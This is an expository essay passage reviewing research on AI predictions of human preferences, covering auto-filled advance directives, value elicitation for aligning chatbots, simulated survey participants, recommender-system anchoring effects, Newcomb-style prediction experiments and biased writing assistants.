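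Earp and colleagues think this approach has been tried long enough. They cite decades of campaigns that did little to increase the number of directives, and a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influenced decisions at the end of life or made care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the results are mixed, but they see this as a reason for better planning tools that people can easily revisit and revise.

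### When the patient could have been asked

A proposal by Ballantyne and Style, which Earp and colleagues support, combines the two approaches. A personalised predictor could "auto-fill" an advance directive while the person is still well, and the person could then edit or approve it. Earp and colleagues expect this to produce more and better directives. If planning has as little effect as the review they cite suggests, having more directives might not help much, so the proposal depends on the auto-filled ones being better.

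Suppose Marta's father, Henrik, is 74 and in good health. A model trained on his emails and medical records predicts that he would want CPR.

If Henrik collapses without a directive, the prediction doesn't take the choice away from him, because he can't answer. The doctors can compare it with what Marta remembers. She might tell them that he spoke differently after his brother spent two years in a nursing home, and they could decide to believe her.

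Now suppose Henrik is at his kitchen table with the form in front of him. The model makes the same prediction from the same data, and the box next to "resuscitation" is already marked yes. He thinks it sounds right and signs. Like most people in the Swiss survey, he overestimates how many patients survive, so he has no reason to object. If his doctor had asked an open question, they might have talked about survival rates and his brother, and he might have said yes for now, but no once he needed full-time care.

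Henrik's signature also changes the prediction's status. In the hierarchy that Funer and Hempeler describe, an inference about a patient's wishes ranks below anything the patient expressly decided. Before Henrik signed, Marta's memory could outweigh the model's prediction. Now the prediction has become his directive, and the doctors should follow it even if Marta objects. This makes the model's mistakes much harder to correct, even though it is no more accurate than before.

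### A draft to think with, or a draft to sign

There is a good case for showing Henrik a draft. People put off these forms because they are long and because it is unpleasant to imagine being in a coma. As the business students showed with their list of objectives, it is also easier to recognise what matters than to think of it unprompted. Henrik may not know what to write about dialysis but see at once that a paragraph refusing it is wrong, and so learn something about his own wishes.

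In the closest experiment, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), only 15 people, all aged 40 or over, trained an AI agent built on GPT-4o to speak for them. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing about CPR. In each round, participants set out their preferences and then decided about CPR. They and the agent agreed 86.7% of the time. Participants imagined various roles for such an agent, from a teaching tool that prompts reflection to a proxy whose decisions a human would approve.

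The agreement figure can't be compared with the prototype's 70.6%, because this agent had received each person's preferences directly. It also doesn't show whether training the agent helped anyone think, since people can reach agreement with an agent either by teaching it well or by deferring to it.

The argument against giving Henrik a draft is that he can approve it in two minutes without ever picturing the nursing home. He may also anchor on the first answer he sees, especially when it comes from a system that has read all his emails. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools may nudge people towards certain choices, oversimplify difficult trade-offs or supply false information that patients take as fact. Nobody could tell from the directive whether Henrik had thought about it for a week or merely approved the draft.

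The design of the draft probably matters a good deal. Funer and Hempeler describe a tool that would show users what percentage of people like them would choose CPR if their chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%. This would give Henrik a reason to ask about his own chances, but he would still have to decide for himself. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system now in development that would show which values lie behind each suggestion and point out conflicts. If Henrik had said that independence mattered most to him and then accepted every treatment on the list, the system could prompt him to explain the apparent conflict.

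A safer version of auto-fill would let Henrik answer first and then show him the prediction, so that he and his doctor could discuss any differences between the two. This would give less help to people who struggle to start with an empty form, and some would still give up. For them, a predicted draft may be better than no directive, provided the form records which answers they wrote and which they only approved. A doctor reading it ten years later could then give Marta's memory more weight if it conflicted with an answer the model had filled in.

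## Asking people what values an AI model should follow

Henrik's directive affects only his own care. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide how it will answer millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is. Suppose a parent writes that her ten-year-old son spends all day at the computer and won't do his homework. The chatbot could tell her to take the computer away, or suggest finding out what the boy likes about it. Both answers are reasonable, and if the company asks nobody else, its own staff will choose between them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the values language models express reflect only a limited part of society.

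Developers have three main ways of asking. Suppose they ask Ruth, a retired teacher who thinks parents should be firm. In pairwise rating, she reads two replies to the parent and picks the one she prefers. The developers train a second model to predict thousands of such choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. Ratings are quick to collect, but raters don't give their reasons, so the developers can't tell whether Ruth picked the firm reply because she believes in discipline or because it was shorter. Raters also don't always notice when somebody swaps their rating for the opposite one.

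Developers can also ask people to vote on statements about how an AI should behave. Anyone can read the winning statements and argue about them, but they are often vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example "The AI should always do the right thing." Ruth and a neighbour who would never take a child's computer away could both vote for that.

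An interviewer can ask Ruth what she means. Interviewing thousands of people used to cost too much, but a language model can now ask the questions.

### Five minutes of questions, then a test

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GATE (generative active task elicitation), a method the team first described in 2023. A person answers questions from GPT-4 for five minutes. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asks open questions, asks yes-or-no questions or invents examples for the person to judge. It then uses the transcript to estimate how likely the person is to say yes to each of a set of new cases. The person also judges these cases.

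If GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.8 that Ruth will want to read an article about school discipline, it scores 0.8 when she says yes and 0.2 when she says no. After each minute of the interview, Li and colleagues calculated how much this score had improved over having no interview. They then took the area under the resulting curve, so a method that reached the same improvement sooner did better.

The 388 participants each chose which of 16 articles they would read, decided in which of 28 situations it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or judged which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. Some wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions, and in the article task others labelled existing articles. Open questions beat all the alternatives in the article and email tasks, and did about as well as written descriptions in the bread task. Part of the advantage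 was speed, since fewer of the differences were statistically significant when Li and colleagues compared only the final scores.

GATE treats the person's decisions about the test cases as the correct answers and uses the interview only to predict them. But participants also reported that the chatbot had raised considerations they had not thought of, more so for bread and email addresses than for articles. People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they had covered what they like to read at 5.3 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

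New considerations can also change what a person wants. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that people who had been interviewed said yes to each test case about as often as people who had written a description, so the interviews probably did not push everyone in the same direction. The comparison could still miss changes that cancelled out, for example if a question about a starving child made Ruth more lenient and one about a struggling baker made somebody else stricter. The people who wrote descriptions may also have changed their minds, since they had just spent up to five minutes thinking about the subject.

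GATE's score can't distinguish good prediction from persuasion, because people judge the test cases after the interview. If the chatbot talked Ruth into a simple rule about stealing, her decisions would become easier to predict and the score would go up.

A chatbot can also get stuck on one topic. In another test, a user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral, an open model, asked more than ten questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for disasters.

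### Turning an opinion into a value

Klingefjord and colleagues use the interview to look for the value behind an opinion. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and considers important in themselves. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second check reflects what the person values.

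Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, would take Ruth through these steps:

1. Ruth picks the homework question from three on offer and says that the chatbot should tell the parent to take the computer away. (The other two concern a Christian girl considering an abortion and the weapons used by the January 6 rioters.)
2. GPT-4 asks what she pays attention to when she deals with a child like this. If she can't say, it asks about a time she handled it well, or about somebody she admires. She remembers a colleague who got pupils to make small promises and keep them.
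3. GPT-4 writes a *values card* with a title and a short list of things to look for, such as chances for the boy to keep a promise he has made. Ruth edits it until she is satisfied.
4. She reads three short stories in which an invented person moves from one participant's value to another's, and says whether that person became wiser.
5. If most people who judge a story say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows together make up the *moral graph*.

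A new value is "wiser" here if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by capturing more clearly what mattered about the old one or by balancing the old one against something else. To find the leading values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages. It gives more weight to an arrow from a value that is itself well supported. If people think that value A is wiser than B, and others think that D is wiser than A, D benefits from the support for A even though nobody compared D with B.

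In a trial with 500 Americans, half finished within about 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values because it throws this learning away. An average gives equal weight to someone who has just started thinking about abortion and someone who has faced the decision. They looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in but fell slightly when values were ranked by direct votes. They had hoped for this result, but it covers one value on one question,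 and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

The stories are a bigger weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have approved of a change because its story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could measure it by writing a second story for each pair of values, with the change reversed, and counting how many people approve of both.

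The method also avoids some disagreements by definition. If a participant says "Abortion is murder", the chatbot treats this as a slogan and asks about the participant's own past choices. Supporters of abortion rights may be able to accept the resulting card, but the participant may still want abortion to be illegal. In the method's defence, people whose first answers were ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did.

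Participants might also have liked any warm and fairly general card, as Forer's students liked their identical personality profiles. When participants chose which values suited their question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards were general enough to suit almost any question.

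### Putting a chatbot's principles to a vote

In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model uses the list to judge which of two replies is better, and these judgments replace many of the human ratings in training. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, had members of the public supply the principles instead.

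The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and gave them 21 sample statements to start with. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees:

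GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in group A agrees with another statement but only 60% of group B does, it scores 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 and fails. When group A is twice as large as group B, the second statement has slightly more support overall (86.7% compared with 86%).

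*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as still involving a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the probabilities protects a minority only if its members vote alike and the software identifies them as a group. People with disabilities, for example, were probably spread across both groups. The vote still served them fairly well, because the public's list included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's list had no specific focus on accessibility.

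The researchers made many judgments. They chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They also removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. Many current models can send messages and fill in forms, so a new vote would have to include that statement.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution emphasized objectivity more. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

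Its answers to opinion-poll questions were also two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides. People can hold strong opinions and still want an impartial chatbot, so a company that predicted the public's political opinions and trained a model to share them would have misjudged what these participants wanted.

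This method treats people's votes as the answer to what values the model should follow. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated this for any particular principle. A voter who wanted the chatbot to be "respectful" could not tell from the results whether it had become more respectful.

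### What the companies have asked since 2025

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which it had instructed to apply the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so it may have ranked replies partly by what people usually like.

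OpenAI then tried two ways of turning these disagreements into rules. In the first, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, which a model checked against participants' written reasons. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would value a reply that recognized indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this.

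OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not show the final proposals to the participants. A rule inferred from their rankings is a prediction of what they would support, and OpenAI says that confirming the prediction would require asking them. It also says that people judged replies without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might prefer a permissive reply to a request for erotica without thinking about children who use the same chatbot.

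Anthropic has used interviews on a much larger scale. After a test with 1,250 professionals, it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and followed up on the answers (*What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, March 2026). Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible, some named a different wish, such as more time with their families. A worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

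These follow-up questions may have helped people notice what they really wanted. But asking what productivity is for implies it must be for something else, and a person who enjoys working efficiently for its own sake might mention family because it seems like a suitable answer. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns and spoke only to people who already used Claude.

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, for its first Public Record. Participants chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases. In the interviews, only 9.4% of people mainly wanted AI to solve problems for society, including disease. The two groups differed, and they were also asked different questions. The interviewer asked what AI would do "for you" if you could wave a magic wand, which invites a personal answer, while the survey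 listed curing diseases as an option, including for people who might not have thought of it themselves.

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, warn that fixed answer options can shape what people think and miss what they already have in mind. In their study, 571 people in Germany talked about migration with an AI interviewer and then answered standard survey questions. The interviews brought out reasons that the survey did not cover. Wuttke and colleagues imagine three people who oppose immigration equally strongly on a survey scale. One has struggled to find a flat, another likes his immigrant colleagues but thinks the overall numbers are excessive, and a third has absorbed her family's view without thinking much about it. A company would learn little from their identical scores about how a chatbot should discuss migration with them.

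Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o, but it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they kept the older model. They recommend using AI interviews in addition to surveys and human interviewers.

### Simulated participants

A company could also skip the new questions and ask a model to answer as each person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. Each had a two-hour spoken interview with an AI about their life and views, then completed surveys, economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person. The table shows how often different predictions matched people's original answers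 to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Claude with the person's demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
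| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was 85% of people's own consistency, so the raw rate of agreement was lower. On the same calculation, the current interview-based simulations reach 87% (69.4 ÷ 79.5), but always guessing the most common answer reaches 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency a simulation closes. The demographic profile closes about a twentieth of that gap, the interview half, and the interview and survey together two-thirds.

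People's own consistency is a useful benchmark for a model that predicts their answers, but a model can exceed it. Suppose Ruth says yes to a certain question nine times out of ten, more or less at random. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. The model scores higher by ignoring her wavering, which may be the part that matters if she is still making up her mind.

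The simulations did worst at predicting how people would act in economic games. Those given interview or survey answers did no better than those given a demographic profile, and no simulation predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice did. Claude played too much like someone trying to maximise earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how they will behave when money is involved.

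The simulated people were also too similar to one another, and each one's attitudes were too consistent. In the five experiments, simulations based on demographic profiles typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by a factor of 4.9. In one experiment, the demographic simulations showed a significant effect even though the real participants did not.

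### A rehearsal or a replacement

Simulated participants are useful for rehearsing a consultation. Before their study, Wuttke and colleagues had team members play respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview. A model could play hundreds of them overnight, which might show that an interviewer gets stuck on one topic, as Mixtral did. Simulations can also give a rough idea of average opinion. Adding interviews and survey answers to the demographic profile roughly halved the error in the averages.

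Researchers should be careful about using simulations to decide how many participants an experiment needs. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. If a simulation exaggerates the effect 4.9 times, researchers will recruit about 1/24 of the people they need, such as 100 instead of 2,400.

There is less evidence that simulations can replace people on moral questions. Li and colleagues also tested their interview methods on invented characters played by a language model. For articles and email addresses, these tests predicted fairly well which methods would work best with real people, but for stealing bread they did not. The characters were crude (one was simply a follower of Kant's ethics), and a newer model given a real interview might do better. Someone would still have to interview the person first, so the simulation would only replace later questions.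 That could still save a lot of time, since even a short interview may be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Consultation is also supposed to give people a say. Huang and colleagues follow the argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process, and they note that all their participants had an equal chance to express views and vote. If a company simulates Ruth's vote, she doesn't get that chance, even if the simulation votes exactly as she would have. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and announcing that simulated citizens had approved a company's rules would probably not increase that trust.

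Most Americans had no say in the public constitution either, since Huang and colleagues consulted only 1,002 people. The rest had to rely on strangers to represent them, and a good simulation might represent Ruth better than a stranger does. That is a fair point about surveys that only count opinions, but the 1,002 people could also propose statements that no researcher had written, object to the ones on offer, and complain afterwards if the company ignored them. Other people could check the published votes. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) provides some of this accountability by asking the public for questions about AI and promising to report what the company does about them.

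People can also change their minds during a consultation. A simulation built from Ruth's opening opinion would keep producing the advice that parents should take the computer away, even after Ruth had moved on to promises. Klingefjord and colleagues would call this change learning, though a sceptic could say that GPT-4 had led her there. Researchers could look for such changes by building a simulation of each participant from a first interview, then having a random half discuss their values with other people. A month later, they would ask everyone the same questions. If the simulations were less accurate for the people who had the discussions, those people had probably changed their minds in ways that their first interviews did not predict.

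## When people learn that a machine has predicted their preference

Park and colleagues could compare their simulations with people's real answers because nobody in the study saw a prediction before answering. Everyday software often shows the prediction first. A film website might show Marta a predicted rating of four stars before she watches a film, then collect her own rating afterwards.

A recommender system estimates how much a person would like something new, usually from the ratings of people with similar tastes. It treats the person's later rating as the correct answer, which only works if the estimate doesn't influence that rating.

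### A sitcom with a predicted rating

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments, described in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. The journal version is *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had randomly assigned it to be either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Some people saw this rating before the episode, and others saw it afterwards but before giving their own.

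People who saw the high prediction before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78, a medium-to-large difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The predictions had much the same effect when people saw them after the episode (3.43 and 2.88). Since those people had already finished watching, this suggests that the predictions mostly affected how people chose a rating.

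Two other groups saw the same numbers with a warning that the system was at an early stage and its prediction tentative. Their averages were 0.25 stars apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues report an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, although their averages imply about 0.27. They conclude that people are less influenced by a system that seems unreliable. This is plausible, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 stars could be due to chance.

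In the second experiment, 197 people rated television programmes they knew, and a real recommender system then picked one they had not seen and would probably rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The researchers showed some people the real prediction, raised or lowered it by 1.5 stars for others, and showed the rest no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the real prediction when people saw the raised number and 0.12 below it when they saw the lowered one, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Showing people the real prediction rather than none made no difference to the average rating.

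In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes, then another 40 with a predicted rating beside each one. The researchers had changed 30 of these predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars, up or down. On average, people's ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star of change in the prediction. The effect varied a good deal from person to person, and some people showed no sign of moving towards the predicted rating.

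### How a wrong prediction can look more accurate

Suppose Marta's true liking for a film is 3 stars and the website shows her a prediction of 4. If her rating moves toward the prediction by 0.35 stars for each star of difference, as the joke ratings did, she gives the film 3.35. (A real website would probably make her round this to 3.5.) The prediction was wrong by one star, but the website records an error of only 0.65.

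The website also learns from her rating. Suppose Marta then watches two very similar films, which she also likes at 3 stars, and each time the website moves its prediction halfway towards her last rating.

| Film | Prediction shown | Marta's rating | Recorded error | Real error | Prediction if she never saw one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.00 | 3.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Second | 3.68 | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 3.50 |
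| Third | 3.46 | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 3.25 |

The predictions still approach 3, because seeing a prediction moves Marta's rating only part of the way toward it. But they approach 3 more slowly than if she rated the films without seeing a prediction, and the website underestimates its error by about a third each time.

This assumes that the prediction changes Marta's rating without changing how much she likes the film. If seeing the 4 made her enjoy it more, 3.35 could be an accurate rating, and the prediction would have been partly self-fulfilling. The sitcom experiment gives some evidence against that possibility, since the number had an equally strong effect on people who had already seen the episode.

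The example may also exaggerate what happens when a website shows honest predictions. In the television experiment, ratings clustered no more tightly around the real predictions when people could see them, as they should have if people generally moved a third of the way towards the number they saw. The gap between rating and prediction had a standard deviation of 0.96 stars for people who saw the real prediction and 0.94 for people who saw none. For the jokes, the figures were 0.97 and 1.07. The evidence that people follow a prediction is much clearer when somebody has raised or lowered it, as a shop might do for products it wants to sell.

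### Songs, prices and lists without numbers

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews later experiments that found the same effect with films and songs. "Preference pollution" is the paper's term for a recommendation's influence on a person's later rating.

In one set of experiments, people named the price they would pay for digital songs. Raising the predicted rating they were shown by one star raised that price by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. People were spending real money, so careless clicking is a less likely explanation.

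In an experiment with jokes, seeing the average rating from other users influenced people about as much as seeing a prediction made for them. Showing both numbers together had no more effect than showing one.

The researchers also tested seven ways of displaying a prediction. Graphical displays influenced people less than numbers did, but none removed the effect. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable bias. A website could therefore help Marta find a film without showing her a predicted rating.

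These results are fairly consistent, but most of them come from the same research group. Cosley and colleagues (2003) had earlier found a similar effect when people re-rated films. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day. If Marta rated the film again a month later without seeing a prediction, she might go back to 3 stars.

### Two boxes and a hidden prediction

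In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied predictions of what people would do next, which those people could not see. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical thought experiment.

In their version, Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant knows these rules but not the prediction, and the contents of Box B are fixed before they choose.

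| AI's prediction | Participant takes both boxes | Participant takes only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B, so it contains $3 | $4 | $3 |
| Both boxes, so Box B is empty | $1 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the AI has predicted. But someone who believes the AI can foresee the choice may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, while those who take both usually find it empty. Naito and Shirado call the first argument causal reasoning and the second evidential reasoning.

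In the first study, 100 people were told that an AI had predicted their choice, and another 100 were told that a random wheel had determined what was in Box B. In the AI group, 41 people took only Box B, compared with 26 in the wheel group. No AI was making predictions, and the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group.

The second study, with 601 people, found a larger difference. When a random generator filled Box B, 15.3% took that box alone, compared with 45.0% when participants believed an AI had filled it. Another group first exchanged messages with a chatbot that asked about their attitude to risk and finished by claiming to know what they would do. In that group, 42.0% took only Box B, and the conversation did not significantly change the effect.

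Across the two studies, the odds ratio was 3.39. In the first study, the odds of taking only Box B rather than both boxes were 41 to 59 with the AI and 26 to 74 with the wheel, a ratio of about 2. The second study's ratio was above 4. Even in that study, the proportion of people who gave up the dollar rose a little less than threefold, so an odds ratio of 3.39 does not mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up.

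### Why people gave up the dollar

Participants in the second study thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. That is too low to justify taking only Box B, even for someone who reasons evidentially. If *p* is the chance that the prediction is correct, the average payoffs are:

- Only Box B: 3*p* dollars
- Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars

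Taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI's accuracy, *p*, is above two-thirds. At 62%, Box B alone is worth an average of $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. Some participants must have thought the AI was more accurate than this, but people who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy on average.

Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they saw their own choice as linked to the AI's prediction. Their statistical model is consistent with this explanation, but it gives only an 82.6% probability that the AI made people more likely to see such a link, below the usual 95% threshold.

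Some participants may have misunderstood the game, even though everyone had passed a comprehension test. A few seem to have treated it as a contest to outwit the AI. One expected the AI to predict a careful choice, "so I did the opposite." If the AI had predicted a careful choice, Box B would have been empty and the participant would have earned nothing.

Participants also had little reason to trust the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado withheld information about accuracy to see what people would assume, so their results show more about people's assumptions about AI than about how they would respond to a predictor with a proven record. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes a similar objection to an experiment on 40 people that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992, arguing that it was not a genuine Newcomb problem.

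Unlike the experiments with sitcoms and jokes, these studies give little reason to think that anyone's tastes changed. Participants presumably preferred more money to less throughout, and they rarely explained their choice by saying that they liked one option better. The AI seems to have changed their beliefs about how to get the money. If Marta left Box A behind, a model trained on her choices might infer that she doesn't care about a dollar, when she was trying to get three.

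The effect isn't specific to AI either. In the third study, 303 people read about three imagined situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would go to interviews elsewhere. They then decide whether to accept an interview with another company. Across the three situations, 10.6% gave up the extra opportunity when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The choices had no real consequences, and a real applicant might be less willing to turn down an interview. But on this evidence human experts are at least as influential as AI, and some participants said they did not trust AI to make such predictions.

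### A prediction that came true because people changed

In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times. After each round, they saw what the AI had predicted and how much they had earned. For about half of them, the program always predicted that they would take only Box B. For the others, it always predicted that they would take both.

The program's predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the fifth because the participants changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that helps make itself come true.

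Almost all of the improvement came from the people the program always predicted would take both boxes. By the fifth round, 30.6% of them still took only Box B, so the program was right about roughly 69% of them. It was right about only half of the other group.

The payoffs could explain this. When the program always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and could earn a dollar by taking both. People would probably learn to do this with any box that was always empty, whether or not they thought an AI had predicted their choice. The study had no comparison group with a random generator, so it cannot separate learning about the money from the influence of the prediction.

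The result still matters outside the laboratory, because predictions often determine what people can get. If legal aid lawyers use a model to decide what to offer tenants, the model could seem to improve in the same way.

### Testing a prediction without showing it

If people see a prediction before they answer, their agreement with it cannot show that it was accurate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this can distort a test of a language model. Crowdworkers read excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic and marked which themes came up.

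Without help, a majority of the five workers reading each excerpt chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Schroeder and colleagues then treated the workers' labels as the correct answers and scored GPT-4 against them. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

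The people using the suggestions also felt more confident, though they worked no faster. Some of them may have been right to follow GPT-4, which could have noticed themes they would have missed, but we can't tell this from the higher score. *The LLM Effect* (2024) also found this shift among expert annotators, whose agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions.

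These people were interpreting what others had said, but the same problem arises when people approve predictions of their own wishes or accept autocomplete suggestions. For example, Henrik's signature on a pre-filled directive is poor evidence that the model predicted what he would have written himself.

The simplest solution is to ask people first and show them the prediction afterwards. A website that wants to keep showing predictions could hide them from a random group of users and measure the predictions' accuracy only on that group. It could also change some predictions at random, as Adomavicius and colleagues did, to measure how strongly the predictions shown influence people, but this would mislead its users.

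*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses another kind of check, based on MovieLens, a film recommendation website that asked members to guess how they would rate films they said they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.59 for the best model the researchers trained and 0.34 for the website's predictions. MovieLens normally displays its predictions beside films, which should have made them look more accurate, but they still did much worse than the members' guesses.

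People's own guesses might also influence their later ratings. Someone who has guessed four stars may give four stars to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members had rated but, at least 30 days later, said they had not seen. The new guesses could not have affected the old ratings, and the correlation between them was still 0.67. The check isn't perfect, because some members may have half-remembered these films. The trained models also did at least as well as the members on this set, which was mostly older films with many ratings.

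In the main sample, adding members' guesses to everything the models already used reduced the squared prediction error by 26%. The guesses therefore contained information that the rating history did not. But members ignored 98.8% of the requests for a guess, so a website that relied on asking would learn about only a small fraction of its films.

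## Suggested words and altered records that people take as their own

When a film website shows Marta a predicted rating of four stars, she can see that the rating came from the website. With autocomplete, it is harder to keep track of which words came from the software. It guesses how a sentence will continue, and if the writer presses a key, the guess becomes part of what the writer has said.

### Essays written with a slanted assistant

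In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test whether such suggestions change what writers think. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. As people typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

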